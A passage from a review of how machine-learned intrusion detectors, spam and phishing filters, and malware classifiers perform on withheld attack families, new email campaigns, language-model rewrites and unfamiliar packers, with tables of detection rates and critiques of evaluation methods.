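With Fuzzers withheld, the forest still classified 96.9% of all test records correctly because harmless traffic made up 87% of the data, so overall accuracy would have hidden the failure. The researchers also did not hold the false-positive rate constant, which complicates the comparison between classes. The forest flagged 0.06% of harmless traffic in the Fuzzers run and between 0.33% and 0.38% in the others. The rate was probably lower in the Fuzzers run because some Fuzzers traffic looks much like harmless traffic, so a detector that never trained on it treats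 more of the similar traffic as safe. At a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, the forest would probably have caught more than 15% of Fuzzers, but the published figures don't show how many more.

To explain the weak results, the team measured the Wasserstein distance between the features of the training and test sets when one class is missing from training. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. For most classes it averaged about 0.2, but on the NetFlow features it was 0.9 for Fuzzers and 1.0 for Exploits. This pattern matches the detection rates well.

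On the original features, distance corresponds poorly to detection rate. Generic attacks had the largest distance, 1.0, but the neural network caught 96% of them. Fuzzers and Exploits both had a distance of about 0.5, but the detectors caught 15% to 20% of one and at least 90% of the other. The measure compares whole datasets, so it also depends on how large the missing class is. It needs examples of that class, so an operator could not use it to predict how well a detector will do on an attack nobody has recorded.

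### Four detectors at a fixed false-positive rate

Zaro's protocol, described at the start, holds the false-positive rate at 1% and repeats every run with five random samples, or seeds. The study is a single-author preprint, and its experiment code and results for each seed are public. An AI assistant wrote and ran the code under the author's direction.

The traffic comes from CIC-IDS2017, five days of recordings from a test network. Other researchers had found serious labelling errors in it, so Zaro used a corrected release and also removed about 385,000 records, nearly all of them exact duplicates. That left 1.7 million flows (statistical summaries of connections), each with 82 features. Six attack families were large enough to test, ranging from 104 to 171,634 flows.

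Zaro compared a random forest and XGBoost with two neural networks. The 1D-CNN detects local patterns along the list of features, and the FT-Transformer adapts the architecture behind language models to tables of numbers. On new flows from families in the training data, all four models detected at least 99.9% of attacks. Zaro treats these scores as upper limits rather than estimates of field performance, because the random split can put flows from one attack session in both the training and test data. The next table gives the mean detection rate over five seeds when the family being tested is left out of training.

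| Withheld family | Test flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS (flooding from one machine) | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS (flooding from many machines) | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
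| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Mean of six families | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

Four detectors that performed almost equally well on known attacks differed by more than 50 points on new ones. Although the two flooding families resemble each other, training on one did not help equally in detecting the other. The neural networks caught all DDoS flows after training on DoS, but only about 4% of DoS flows after training on DDoS.

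Several of the means are far from the result of any single run. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four, and the random forest's results on port scans, described earlier, split in a similar way. The runs differed only in the sample of training flows and the detector's random starting state. A single botnet run could therefore have made the detector look either strong or useless. Zaro draws no conclusion about the botnet or web-attack families because they are so small, and the means over six families are also quite uncertain.

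### Detectors meant for unknown attacks

Zaro next checked whether methods designed for unknown attacks would do better, using an isolation forest, which looks for items that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, and an autoencoder. Both were trained on harmless traffic alone, so every attack was new to them. On average the isolation forest caught 10.5% of attack flows and the autoencoder 4.6%, far less than the random forest. Their mean AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.90, so most attacks looked stranger than most harmless flows, but not stranger than the oddest 1% of them, which is the difficulty Sommer and Paxson described. Port scans were an exception. The isolation forest caught 61.0% of them, more than any supervised detector's average.

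These results look very different from some earlier ones, such as the near-perfect anomaly detection that Redino and colleagues reported. According to Sarhan and colleagues, another team's autoencoder reached 75% to 98% on the original CIC-IDS2017 data, but that team did not measure false alarms, so the percentages are hard to interpret.

Zaro's other alternative was a simple open-set method. Zaro trained the random forest and XGBoost to classify traffic by attack family instead of only as attack or harmless. The detectors raised an alarm if the top class was an attack family, or if it was "harmless" with low confidence. The random forest's mean detection rate on withheld families fell from 76.2% to 67.0%, while XGBoost's rose from 40.2% to 52.7%. Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from the botnet family, where detection rose from 20.6% to 89.9%. Both detectors stayed below 28% on port scans.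 Zaro did not test more sophisticated open-set methods.

### Later traffic and a second network

Zaro repeated the test with a time-ordered split for three of the detectors, leaving out the FT-Transformer for lack of computing power. Mean detection of withheld families fell to 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the 1D-CNN. These drops are small compared with the loss from withholding a family. But the recordings cover only five days, so a time-ordered split is unlikely to capture the slow changes that hurt the Android detectors.

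A second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, comes from a different network and contains attacks with the same six family names. Zaro ran three detectors on it with three seeds.

| Withheld family | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 99.9% | 99.3% | 6.0% |
| DDoS | 100% | 94.3% | 40.6% |
| Port scans | 44.5% | 17.9% | 11.2% |
| Password guessing | 100% | 100% | 7.3% |
| Botnet | 100% | 99.9% | 67.0% |
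| Web attacks | 55.7% | 14.5% | 38.8% |
| Mean of six families | 83.3% | 71.0% | 28.5% |

The three detectors rank the same on the second network as on the first, and port scans and web attacks are again hard for all of them to detect. Other results differed between the networks. XGBoost caught 4.2% of password guessing on the first network and all of it on the second, while the 1D-CNN's detection of DDoS fell from 100% to 40.6%. A detection rate for an attack family therefore applies only to the dataset it was measured on.

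### Altered attacks are a poor substitute for new ones

Real examples of unseen attacks are scarce, so some researchers make artificial ones by altering known attacks. Zaro had planned to do the same and added the withheld families only to check that the artificial attacks behaved like new ones. The artificial attacks behaved differently, and that difference became the subject of the paper.

The altered attacks start from ordinary attack flows. Zaro allowed changes to 42 of the 82 features, the ones an attacker can influence by changing what its own machine sends, and left the victim's responses alone. The main limit allowed a typical feature to roughly double. Zaro ran automated searches for changes within this limit that would push a flow's score below the threshold. The middle column below gives the detection rate under the most damaging search.

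| Detector | Known attacks, altered | Withheld families, mean | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 23.5 |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 59.5 |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65.0 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 71.8 |

A detector could score high after a search for evasive alterations because the search was bad. For the two tree-based detectors, Zaro ruled this out with an exact method on a sample of up to 200 flows per family and seed. The method expresses a detector's trees as a system of equations and constraints, which a solver uses to either find an alteration that escapes detection or prove that none exists within the limit. The solver proved that none exists for at least 99.8% of the sampled flows with the random forest, and for all but a tiny fraction with XGBoost. When Zaro relaxed the limit so that a typical feature could grow fivefold, the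 proofs still covered at least 98.8% of the flows with the random forest and 99.3% with XGBoost.

Such a proof is a certificate, a guarantee that holds for every member of a stated set, here the permitted alterations of one known attack flow. Port scans are not alterations of password guessing or of any other attack family in the training data, so XGBoost could have a nearly perfect certificate and still miss 90% of them.

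Resistance to alteration also did not show which detector of the same type would do better on new families. The random forest and XGBoost tied at 99.7% on resistance, but the random forest caught almost twice as much from withheld families. Of the neural networks, the FT-Transformer withstood alteration better but did slightly worse on new families. The tree-based detectors beat the neural networks on both measures, but with only four detectors, agreement this strong between the measures could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

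Zaro also blended pairs of flows from different known families, another common way to make artificial attacks. The detectors caught between 70.6% and 94.8% of these hybrids, again a much higher share than they caught of real new families.

Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows were internally inconsistent. In some, for example, the stated bytes per second no longer matched the total bytes and the duration. Zaro recalculated the inconsistent features and repeated most of the searches, and the differences in the table hardly changed. Even the corrected flows may not correspond to any traffic that a real machine could send. That would make the altered flows a worse substitute for new attacks, so it does not justify using them as one.

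### Two ways to make the same results look better

XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on port scans but detected only 10% of them. Averaged over all six families, AUROC also ranks the detectors in the wrong order for an operator. XGBoost scored 0.966 and the random forest 0.963, but at the fixed false-positive rate the random forest caught 76.2% of the attacks and XGBoost only 40.2%.

The choice of average has an equally large effect. Zaro calculated three.

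| Detector | Each of six families counts once | Four largest families only | Weighted by test flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 76.2% | 76.0% | 85.1% |
| XGBoost | 40.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| 1D-CNN | 25.8% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| FT-Transformer | 22.8% | 28.2% | 37.1% |

XGBoost's average detection rate rises from 40.2% to 70.0% when families are weighted by their number of test flows, because the two flooding families supply 10,000 of the 14,642 flows and XGBoost catches nearly all of both. Zaro capped each family at 5,000 test flows. Weighting by the full size of each family instead would raise the average to about 94%.

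Using a pooled rate to predict performance on future attacks assumes that they will arrive in the same proportions as the attacks in the test. Floods dominate the count because one flood creates thousands of flows, while a successful web attack may need only a few and do more harm.

### Whether a withheld attack type is a "zero-day"

Sarhan, Redino and Zaro all use "zero-day" in their titles but mean different things by it. Zaro means an attack family that is absent from training. Redino and colleagues mean a tactic or technique that threat researchers have never recorded, so they withheld attacks that work differently from the ones in training and treated an unfamiliar botnet as a known kind of attack. Sarhan and colleagues use the term sometimes for a new kind of threat and sometimes for an unknown vulnerability. Zaro notes that some papers on evasion apply it to altered versions of known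 attacks.

*Zero Day Attacks* reserves the term for attacks on unknown vulnerabilities, which rules out all of these uses. This definition excludes an attack that uses a new technique against a known flaw. It would also exclude every family in these datasets, since the attacks were already familiar when researchers staged them.

The paper's main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in 2021. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, which is among the oldest aims in hacking; only the route was new. The flaw had been in the library for more than eight years, and according to the paper, no learned detector is known to have noticed anything before the disclosure. The paper warns that detectors built to find new behaviour may get credit for catching zero-days when they mostly catch familiar behaviour after a flaw has become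 public.

The evidence behind this is weaker than the definition. The paper reviews 937 incidents from the past twenty years and finds that all of them involved an undisclosed vulnerability and that memory-corruption flaws were the most common kind. But nearly all the records come from two catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities, so it was almost inevitable that every incident would involve a vulnerability.

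Even under the strict definition, it is unclear whether held-out family tests are too generous or too harsh. They would be too harsh if an attacker who breaks in through an unknown flaw then behaves like many earlier ones, because that attack would be easier to catch than a withheld family. They would be too generous if the attack leaves nothing unusual in the traffic. The paper lists Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read a server's memory, among attacks that often look statistically normal. A detector that uses only summary statistics would have little to find in such attacks, however many families it had trained on.

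An older experiment came closer to the strict meaning by withholding vulnerabilities instead of attack types. As Sarhan and colleagues describe it, Holm (2014) ran 356 attacks against Snort, a widely used detector that matches traffic against written rules. Snort detected 17% of the 183 attacks that used vulnerabilities its rules did not cover. The same design would work for a learned detector if its training data ended before the vulnerabilities became public. None of the studies of learned detectors above split its attacks this way.

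## Spam and phishing filters on new campaigns and new disguises

Email has many more attack families than network traffic because spammers and phishers work in campaigns. A campaign is a batch of messages from one template or one sender, such as thousands of copies of a fake parcel notice. Phishing messages impersonate someone the victim trusts in order to get passwords or money. Spam is unwanted advertising, but many datasets mix the two. Senders have also long changed the form of their messages while keeping the content, which is similar to the problem of unseen encodings.

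### Copies on both sides of the split

*Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (2019) treats similar emails that users receive over a long period as one campaign. It matches text approximately because copies differ in small ways, such as the recipient's name. A random split spreads these copies across the training and test sets. If a campaign has only five messages, and each has an 80% chance of landing in the training set, then a message in the test set has a 99.8% chance of having at least one other copy in training. A filter can catch that message by recognising the template, which would be impossible on the first day of a new campaign.

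Hakim, Afzal and colleagues measured this effect in *CyberCane* (2026) using DataPhish 2025, which contains 3,075 original emails and three rewrites of each by language models. After a random split, 2,211 of the 2,300 test emails had another version of the same email in the training set. A detector that looks for similarity to known phishing caught 99.7% of the phishing emails that had another version in the training set, but 82.1% of those that didn't. The second figure is rough because only 89 test emails had no other version there, and they can't all have been phishing, since no whole number out of 89 gives 82.1%.

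Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud (2026), in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification*, fingerprint each email by its subject and first hundred characters, then put all emails with the same fingerprint on the same side of the split to keep campaigns together. Hakim and colleagues group copies, near-copies and rewrites, which reduces the 12,300 emails in DataPhish to 2,699 independent groups. Phishing websites raise the same problem because criminals build many from one kit. The kit is usually unknown, so *PhreshPhish* (2025) drops any test page that is too similar to a training page. Rules based on visible similarity can still miss a campaign whose sender rewrites every message.

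Some recent studies don't split their data by campaign. *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (2026) splits 43,741 messages at random for its text classifiers, and acknowledges that messages with the same sender and template can appear on both sides of the split. *AURA* (2026) splits each of eight email collections before merging them, so every source in its test set is also in its training set.

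### Filters that learn as the mail arrives

The spam track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) instead kept the messages in their original order. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) calls the basic form of this design "immediate feedback".

1. Give the filter the next message in order of arrival.
2. Record the filter's decision, spam or legitimate, and a score for how likely the message is to be spam.
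3. Tell the filter the correct label, so that it can learn before the next message arrives.

Cormack and Lynam (2007), in *Online supervised spam filter evaluation*, ran eleven variants of six open-source filters on 49,086 messages that one person had received over eight months. The test resembled the use of a personal spam filter whose owner corrects every mistake immediately.

The online test includes new campaigns, but its overall score mostly measures how quickly a filter learns them. If a filter misses the first three messages of a 1,000-message campaign and catches the rest, its detection rate on that campaign is 99.7%, but its rate on the first message, when the campaign was still new to it, is zero. Averaging over all messages hides this failure, especially in large campaigns. A researcher could expose it by scoring only the first message of each campaign.

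Hakim and colleagues' results suggest that feedback helps a detector mainly with emails that closely resemble ones it has already been given. When they gave their detector up to 50 labelled phishing emails from the newer collection, excluding any that closely resembled a test email, detection rose by less than one percentage point.

A second version of the TREC test, called "delay", comes closer to a time-ordered split. Cormack and Lynam, in *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, describe 75,419 messages that reached one server between April and July 2007. The filter learns the labels of only the first 10,000 messages, about twelve days' mail at the average rate, then judges the remaining 65,419 without feedback. It therefore gets no labels for campaigns that begin after the cut-off, but the score combines its results on those campaigns with its results on older ones.

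### Withholding whole sources

It is hard to find tests that withhold campaigns one by one and report a detection rate for each, as malware researchers do with families. Researchers more often withhold a whole source of email. Hamid, Jha and Rahimi did this with six public collections in *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (2026). Their classifier counts words and phrases in eleven categories, such as urgency, trust and greed.

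| Withheld source | Emails | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS 2008 | 32,670 | 0.62 | 56.4% |
| Enron | 28,307 | 0.70 | 62.7% |
| SpamAssassin | 5,649 | 0.68 | 64.8% |
| Ling-Spam | 2,854 | 0.84 | 76.9% |
| Nigerian fraud | 3,229 | undefined | 77.3% |
| Nazario phishing | 1,523 | undefined | 28.7% |

The mean AUROC for the first four sources is 0.71, barely below the 0.73 that the classifier reached on a random split. The last two sources contain only malicious email, so accuracy on them is the detection rate. They also come closest to a leave-one-family-out test, because removing them leaves the legitimate training mail unchanged. On a random split, the classifier caught 86% of malicious emails but flagged 46% of legitimate ones. When the Nazario emails were left out of training, it caught only 29% of them.

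Most of the malicious mail in the six collections is spam or fraud that promises a reward, and the classifier had learned to treat words such as "risk" and "problem" as signs of legitimate mail. A warning about a problem with the victim's account could therefore look legitimate to the classifier. This may explain the result on Nazario, though Hamid and colleagues did not test it. They also trained stronger classifiers on the full text of the emails, which reached about 98% accuracy on a random split, but they ran the source test only on the word-category models.

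Ismail and colleagues found a much larger drop in their graduation project. The first version of their classifier, a small language model, caught 98.6% of phishing in its own test set but 0.8% of a separate set of real phishing emails. They then moved about 85% of their real phishing collections into the training data, limited each source's share, and paired phishing emails with nearly identical legitimate ones. The new version caught 87.3% of the 369 held-out real phishing emails. These came from the same collections as the new training data, so this figure measures detection of new messages from familiar sources. The classifier's average F1 in the ordinary test fell from 0.987 to 0.979, so anyone relying on that test would have picked the first version.

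The team saw a similar result when it combined separate scores for an email's text, links and sender. In ordinary cross-validation at a false-positive rate of 1%, a learned combiner caught 99% of phishing and a weighted average caught 63%. The learned combiners performed much worse when the team withheld from training whole groups of synthetic emails that used the same mechanism, so it chose a simpler formula.

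### A new dataset with new legitimate mail

A high detection rate can be misleading when a test changes the legitimate mail too. Hakim and colleagues trained three standard detectors on old email, mostly from the early 2000s, and set the thresholds to flag 1% of the old legitimate mail. On DataPhish, the detectors caught 98% to 100% of phishing but flagged 20% to 23% of legitimate mail. Wang and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when they withheld whole sources of agent Skills.

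For a fairer comparison, Hakim and colleagues also set the thresholds on the new mail, which an operator without labelled mail could not do. The middle column below gives the resulting detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate. In the other two columns, the training and test emails come from the same collections, and the false-positive rates are between 0.8% and 1.6%.

| Detector | Old training mail, old test mail | Old training mail, new test mail | New training mail, new test mail |
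|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 99.9% | 67.8% | 85.7% |
| Embeddings | 99.9% | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.9% | 73.5% | 91.6% |

The nearest-neighbour detector also uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent the meaning of a text. The last column suggests that the new mail is somewhat harder even for a detector trained on similar mail. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the training data. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers removed test emails that closely resembled the old training mail before measuring the middle column.

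Text messages provide a counterexample. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested a detector on Smishtank, an independent collection of scam texts from 2024, and found that it performed well even on messages unlike the training data in meaning. But the training messages ran from 2012 to 2024, and nearly all the Smishtank messages fell within the range of meanings they covered. Older training data would have made the test harder. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared Smishtank with a British collection from 2011, whose typical spam words were "prize", "cash" and "nokia". The newer American messages more often impersonated the postal service or the tax authority.

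### Phishing written by language models

Language models can reword a phishing email without changing the request. Hakim and colleagues tested whether rewording alone defeats a detector. They trained the detector on human-written emails from DataPhish and tested it on language-model rewrites of different originals, with legitimate mail of the same kind in both sets. The control used human-written emails for both training and testing. False-positive rates were close to 1% or below.

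| Detector | Human-written test emails | Model-written test emails |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Embedding classifier | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Similarity to known phishing, by words | 44.0% | 27.2% |
| Similarity to known phishing, by embeddings | 87.6% | 87.7% |

Only the detector that looked for emails with the same words as known phishing did worse on the rewrites. A detector that compares meanings can handle new wording, at least when the rewritten email is still in plain English. The test is weaker evidence about emails that a model writes from scratch, because every rewrite was based on an email written by a person.

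*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tested logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the 88 most convincing of about 300 newly generated emails. The classifier scored 67.0% after basic cleaning of the text and 72.7% after more thorough cleaning. The difference is five emails, too few to show that the extra cleaning helped. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, benchmarked ten phishing detectors and called for tests across different language models and ways of using them. In a held-out family test, each model or method could serve as a family.

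### Spam inside images

In the mid-2000s, spammers began to send their text as pictures, in effect an encoding that any reader could decode. Filters that classified the words of an email found either no words or harmless filler. The anti-spam company IronPort estimated that image spam grew from 1% of all spam in 2005 to 21% in July 2006 (*Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam*, 2006). *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* gives a rise from 10% to 35% during 2006. The starting figures are hard to reconcile, but both estimates show rapid growth.

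Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, warned that putting spam text inside images could make every technique for analysing an email's text ineffective. In August 2006, Arndt, in *Spam in Images*, asked the makers of SpamBayes, a filter that learns from words, for help with a surge of image spam. He wrote that until recently only a few spam messages a day had reached him. Virus Bulletin's *The medium or the message?* (2006) reported that detection rates had dropped further by December. These accounts are much better evidence that text filters failed than of how badly they failed, because they do not follow one unchanged filter through the transition.

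Fumera and colleagues proposed decoding the message first, using optical character recognition (OCR) software to extract the text from the picture. An ordinary text classifier then judges the result, using what it learned from plain text. Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) dates the first OCR add-ons for SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, to early 2006. But the December article describes OCR as slow and inaccurate. Decoding restored detection only when the software could read the message, and *Visual and OCR-Based Features for Detecting Image* points out that the method fails when spammers deliberately distort the text.

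Another approach was to recognise spam images without reading the text in them. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* describes a system that uses conventional methods to catch some spam images, then searches for others that look like them. The prototype had a false-positive rate below 0.001%. The system can stop the rest of a campaign, but only after the conventional methods have caught the first examples.

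### Look-alike characters and normalisation

Character substitution is a milder change of form, in which the sender replaces letters with similar-looking symbols. People can still read the text, but a filter may no longer recognise the words. Language models usually read text in pieces of several characters, and one substitution can turn a familiar piece into unfamiliar ones. If the neighbouring words also contain substitutions, the model loses the context it would need to guess the original.

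The usual remedy is normalisation, which converts the text to a standard form before classification. *BitAbuse* (2025) compares five ways to restore altered phishing text. One looks up each symbol in a table of look-alikes, another applies OCR to each character, and a third uses a spell checker. A character-level language model can also use the surrounding text, unlike a lookup table.

Ismail and colleagues normalise every email in the same way during training and use. To test the final classifier, they applied twelve kinds of meaning-preserving change to phishing emails it already caught, and none of the altered emails escaped. The earlier version had failed this test. Normalisation may not explain all of the improvement, because they had also added altered text to the training data. More importantly, the designers had already thought of all twelve changes. They write that "A new encoding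 calls for a new normalizer, not a new training cycle." This helps once someone has identified the encoding, but until then no normaliser exists for it and the classifier has to judge the text as it stands.

Checks on the sender avoid this difficulty because disguising the text does not change where an email came from. Hakim and colleagues looked up the current public records of sender domains for 140 phishing emails and 180 legitimate ones. Their rules flagged all the phishing emails and 13 legitimate ones. Seven of those false alarms came from domains that no longer exist. The perfect detection rate may have a similar cause, since phishing domains in old collections have probably disappeared too. These checks are also much weaker against an attacker who sends from a hijacked legitimate domain.

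## Malware detectors on packers and obfuscation they were not trained on

Malware authors disguise programs much as spammers disguise text. They usually use a packer, which compresses or encrypts a program and adds code to restore it when it runs. The packed program does the same things as the original, but the file looks very different. Testing a detector on a packer it was not trained on is therefore the closest counterpart in computer security to testing a filter on an unseen encoding.

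### How packers work

Alkhateeb, Ghorbani and Habibi Lashkari (2025), in *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*, describe the basic process.

1. The packer compresses or encrypts the original program.
2. It stores the result in a new file, together with a short piece of code called a stub.
3. When someone opens the new file, the stub runs first and rebuilds the original program in memory.
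4. The stub hands over to the original program, which then runs as usual.

Some packers add several layers. The most complex ones restore only a fragment at a time, so the whole program is never in memory at once.

Detectors that use static features read a file without running it, so much of what they read in a packed file is compressed or encrypted data. But packers usually leave some parts of the file alone. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, packed tens of thousands of Windows programs with nine widely used packers and checked what was left:

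- **The Rich header**, a record of the tools that built the program. Five of the nine packers always keep it, and the other four remove it from 70% to 80% of files.
- **The import table**, which lists the Windows functions a program uses. UPX, a very common packer, keeps one function from each library, while three other packers leave nothing there that helps a detector.
- **Resources**, such as icons, version details and bundled archives. Most packers keep the headers of these resources even when they encrypt the rest.
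- **Header fields**, such as the size of the program's data. Packing changes these values, but they still differ between harmless and malicious programs. Using them alone, a classifier trained on files from one packer was over 90% accurate on other files from that packer.

Sequences of processor instructions survive less well. For three of the packers, a classifier that used only these sequences did no better than guessing.

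Developers of harmless software also use packers, to make files smaller, to stop competitors from studying the code, or to delay pirated copies, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*. Aghakhani's team examined three years of files from a security company's customers and found packing in about 75% of the malware and, at its peak, in 50% of the harmless files. A detector that flagged every packed file would therefore raise false alarms on a large share of legitimate software.

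### Learning the packer instead of the malware

Aghakhani and colleagues used two datasets. The real-world dataset holds 50,724 Windows programs collected in 2017, of which 33,681 are packed malware, 12,647 are packed harmless programs and 4,396 are unpacked harmless programs. It has no unpacked malware. The researchers found 5,752 malicious programs that seemed unpacked, but 18 of the 20 they checked by hand were packed. They discarded all 5,752 because their experiments did not need unpacked malware.

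They made the laboratory dataset by running every program in the first dataset through the nine packers and an encryption tool of their own. The packers failed on many programs, but they still got 341,444 packed files and knew for certain which packer had produced each one. About 95% of the packed files behaved like the originals when run. The results below come from a random forest, which did best in most of the experiments.

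In the first experiment, the researchers imitated a common way of building training sets by training the classifier on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs from the real-world dataset. On new files of the same two kinds, it caught 96.2% of the malware and flagged 2.6% of the harmless programs. It also flagged 23.4% of packed harmless programs, which were absent from its training data. When the team repeated the experiment with malware from the laboratory dataset, the classifier flagged 99.8% of packed harmless programs. The packers probably caused the increase, since the harmless test files now used exactly the same ones as the training malware.

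Adding packed harmless programs to the training set fixes this only if they use the same packers as the malware. To show why, the researchers packed the harmless training programs with four of the packers and the malicious ones with the other five, then swapped the packers in the test set. They repeated this for every such split of the nine packers. Accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, because the classifier had learned to label programs by their packer.

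A random split would probably have given this classifier a near-perfect score, because the label could be predicted from the packer alone. Packers are also easy to tell apart, and a separate classifier named the packer correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

The classifier did much better than the researchers expected when they gave harmless and malicious files the same mix of packers. Even with no unpacked files in training, it caught 88.8% of the malware and flagged 12.2% of the harmless files in a mixed test set. So packed files contain information that separates the two classes, but that information may be unrelated to what the programs do.

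In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained classifiers on six mixes of files from the same real-world dataset, used an explanation tool to list the features that mattered most, and inspected them by hand. When none of the harmless files were packed, the top feature was usually a byte pattern that a common compiler leaves and packing hides. As the share of packed harmless files rose, the classifiers came to rely on traces of digital certificates, which software publishers use to sign their programs. In one run, the top certificate pattern appeared in 69% of packed harmless files but only 6% of packed malware.

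The researchers judged 85% to 90% of the important features to be unrelated to malicious behaviour. That share depends on which features they counted as behaviour, and the explanation tool only approximates the classifier. But the certificate result suggests why equalising the packers is not enough. Once the packer no longer reveals the label, a classifier can still use another accidental difference between the two classes.

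### Withholding one packer at a time

The held-out packer test has the same design as leave-one-family-out. For each of the nine packers, Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on 83,760 files, half of them malicious, from the other eight packers and tested it on 10,470 files from the withheld one. The table compares the results with those of classifiers trained and tested on a single packer. Detection rates are 100% minus the paper's miss rates.

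| Packer | Detection rate, packer in training | False-positive rate, packer in training | Detection rate, packer withheld | False-positive rate, packer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themida | 96.8% | 6.5% | 96.7% | 6.2% |
| Petite | 96.8% | 3.5% | 95.5% | 5.2% |
| MPRESS | 95.8% | 8.1% | 95.5% | 5.4% |
| PELock | 97.3% | 7.2% | 96.3% | 7.3% |
| UPX | 95.0% | 4.0% | 95.7% | 11.2% |
| Obsidium | 95.6% | 5.5% | 96.7% | 17.4% |
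| tElock | 91.2% | 6.1% | 98.0% | 43.7% |
| PECompact | 94.0% | 9.9% | 97.9% | 47.5% |
| kkrunchy | 93.1% | 9.4% | 97.5% | 83.1% |

The classifier fails on three of the nine withheld packers, but its detection rate is high enough to pass on all nine and is highest on those three. On kkrunchy, it caught 97.5% of the malware but also flagged 83.1% of the harmless files. Raising the threshold until only 1% of the harmless kkrunchy files were flagged would have lowered the detection rate, but the published figures don't show by how much.

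The failures have different causes. The classifier had learned to treat certain parts of a file's resources as signs of a harmless program. One was the header of a CAB archive, a bundle of compressed files, which appeared in 28,765 harmless files in the laboratory dataset and only 2,428 malicious ones. Another was the version information. kkrunchy strips this, so harmless files packed with it lost a sign the classifier relied on.

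The trouble with tElock came partly from which programs it could pack. It managed to pack only 181 harmless programs that contained a CAB header, so the harmless tElock files were an unusual selection of programs as well as files in a new form. The same is true to a lesser extent of PECompact.

The high detection rates also call for caution. The laboratory dataset contains the same programs packed in many ways, and the description of the experiment does not mention keeping all versions of a program on the same side of the train-test split. If the researchers did not do this, the classifier may have trained on differently packed versions of many test programs. The detection rates would then measure how well it recognises familiar programs in a new packing, which is easier than recognising new programs in a new packing.

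### The opposite failure

In two further experiments, the team trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on the other. When trained on real-world files and tested on the laboratory files, the classifier caught at least 98% of the malware from every packer but also flagged between 43% and 100% of the harmless files as malicious.

The classifier did much better on some packers when it used fewer features. Using only the Rich header, it flagged 8.4% of harmless files packed with Petite, down from 74.9% with more features, and still caught 98.5% of the malware. It improved on all five packers that always keep this header, but it flagged nearly every harmless file packed with the other four. A detector can work on a new packer if it relies on a feature that the packer preserves, but nobody can choose such a feature in advance for a packer they have never examined.

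Training on the laboratory files and testing on packed real-world files produced the opposite error. The classifier flagged only 7.3% of harmless files but missed about 42% of the malware. Aghakhani and colleagues note that malware authors often write their own packers instead of using the standard ones, which could explain the missed malware. However, the laboratory malware also has an extra layer of packing, because the researchers made it by packing real-world malware that was already packed. Since the test combined unfamiliar packers with a change in the number of layers, it can't show how much each contributed.

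### Whole-program encryption

The standard packers all left some information that a classifier could use. To test a classifier with almost none, Aghakhani and colleagues encrypted entire programs with their own tool, which gives every file the same stub and headers. They trained a classifier on 23,858 of these files and tested it on another 10,226, with equal numbers of harmless and malicious programs in each set.

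The classifier was 72.7% accurate on the encrypted programs, which surprised the researchers because the encryption should have hidden everything. It had relied on file size and the overall randomness of each file's contents, which both differed because the harmless programs in the collection were larger than the malicious ones. Without these two features, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The rest of the advantage came from selecting features on data with more malware than harmless files. When the researchers repeated the selection on balanced data, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

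This failure occurred because the encrypted files held no usable information about the programs inside. The encryption tool was in the training set, so novelty was not the cause, and more training examples would not have added any information. A detector that can't run or decrypt such files can only flag all of them or let all of them through.

### Why packing seemed not to matter in another study

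Dambra and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Across 670 malware families, they found a correlation of 0.015, statistically indistinguishable from zero, between the share of a family's programs that were packed and how accurately their static model detected that family. If packing made malware harder to detect, the correlation should have been negative. The correlation between the share of packed programs and the accuracy of naming the family was 0.0001.

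The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Dambra and colleagues used cross-validation, so every family had programs in both the training and test data, and the packers those families used probably appeared in both too. Their result shows that packing does little harm when the packers are familiar, which fits the single-packer results above. The survey of Windows malware classification had also concluded that machine learning can work on packed files if the packers are not too novel.

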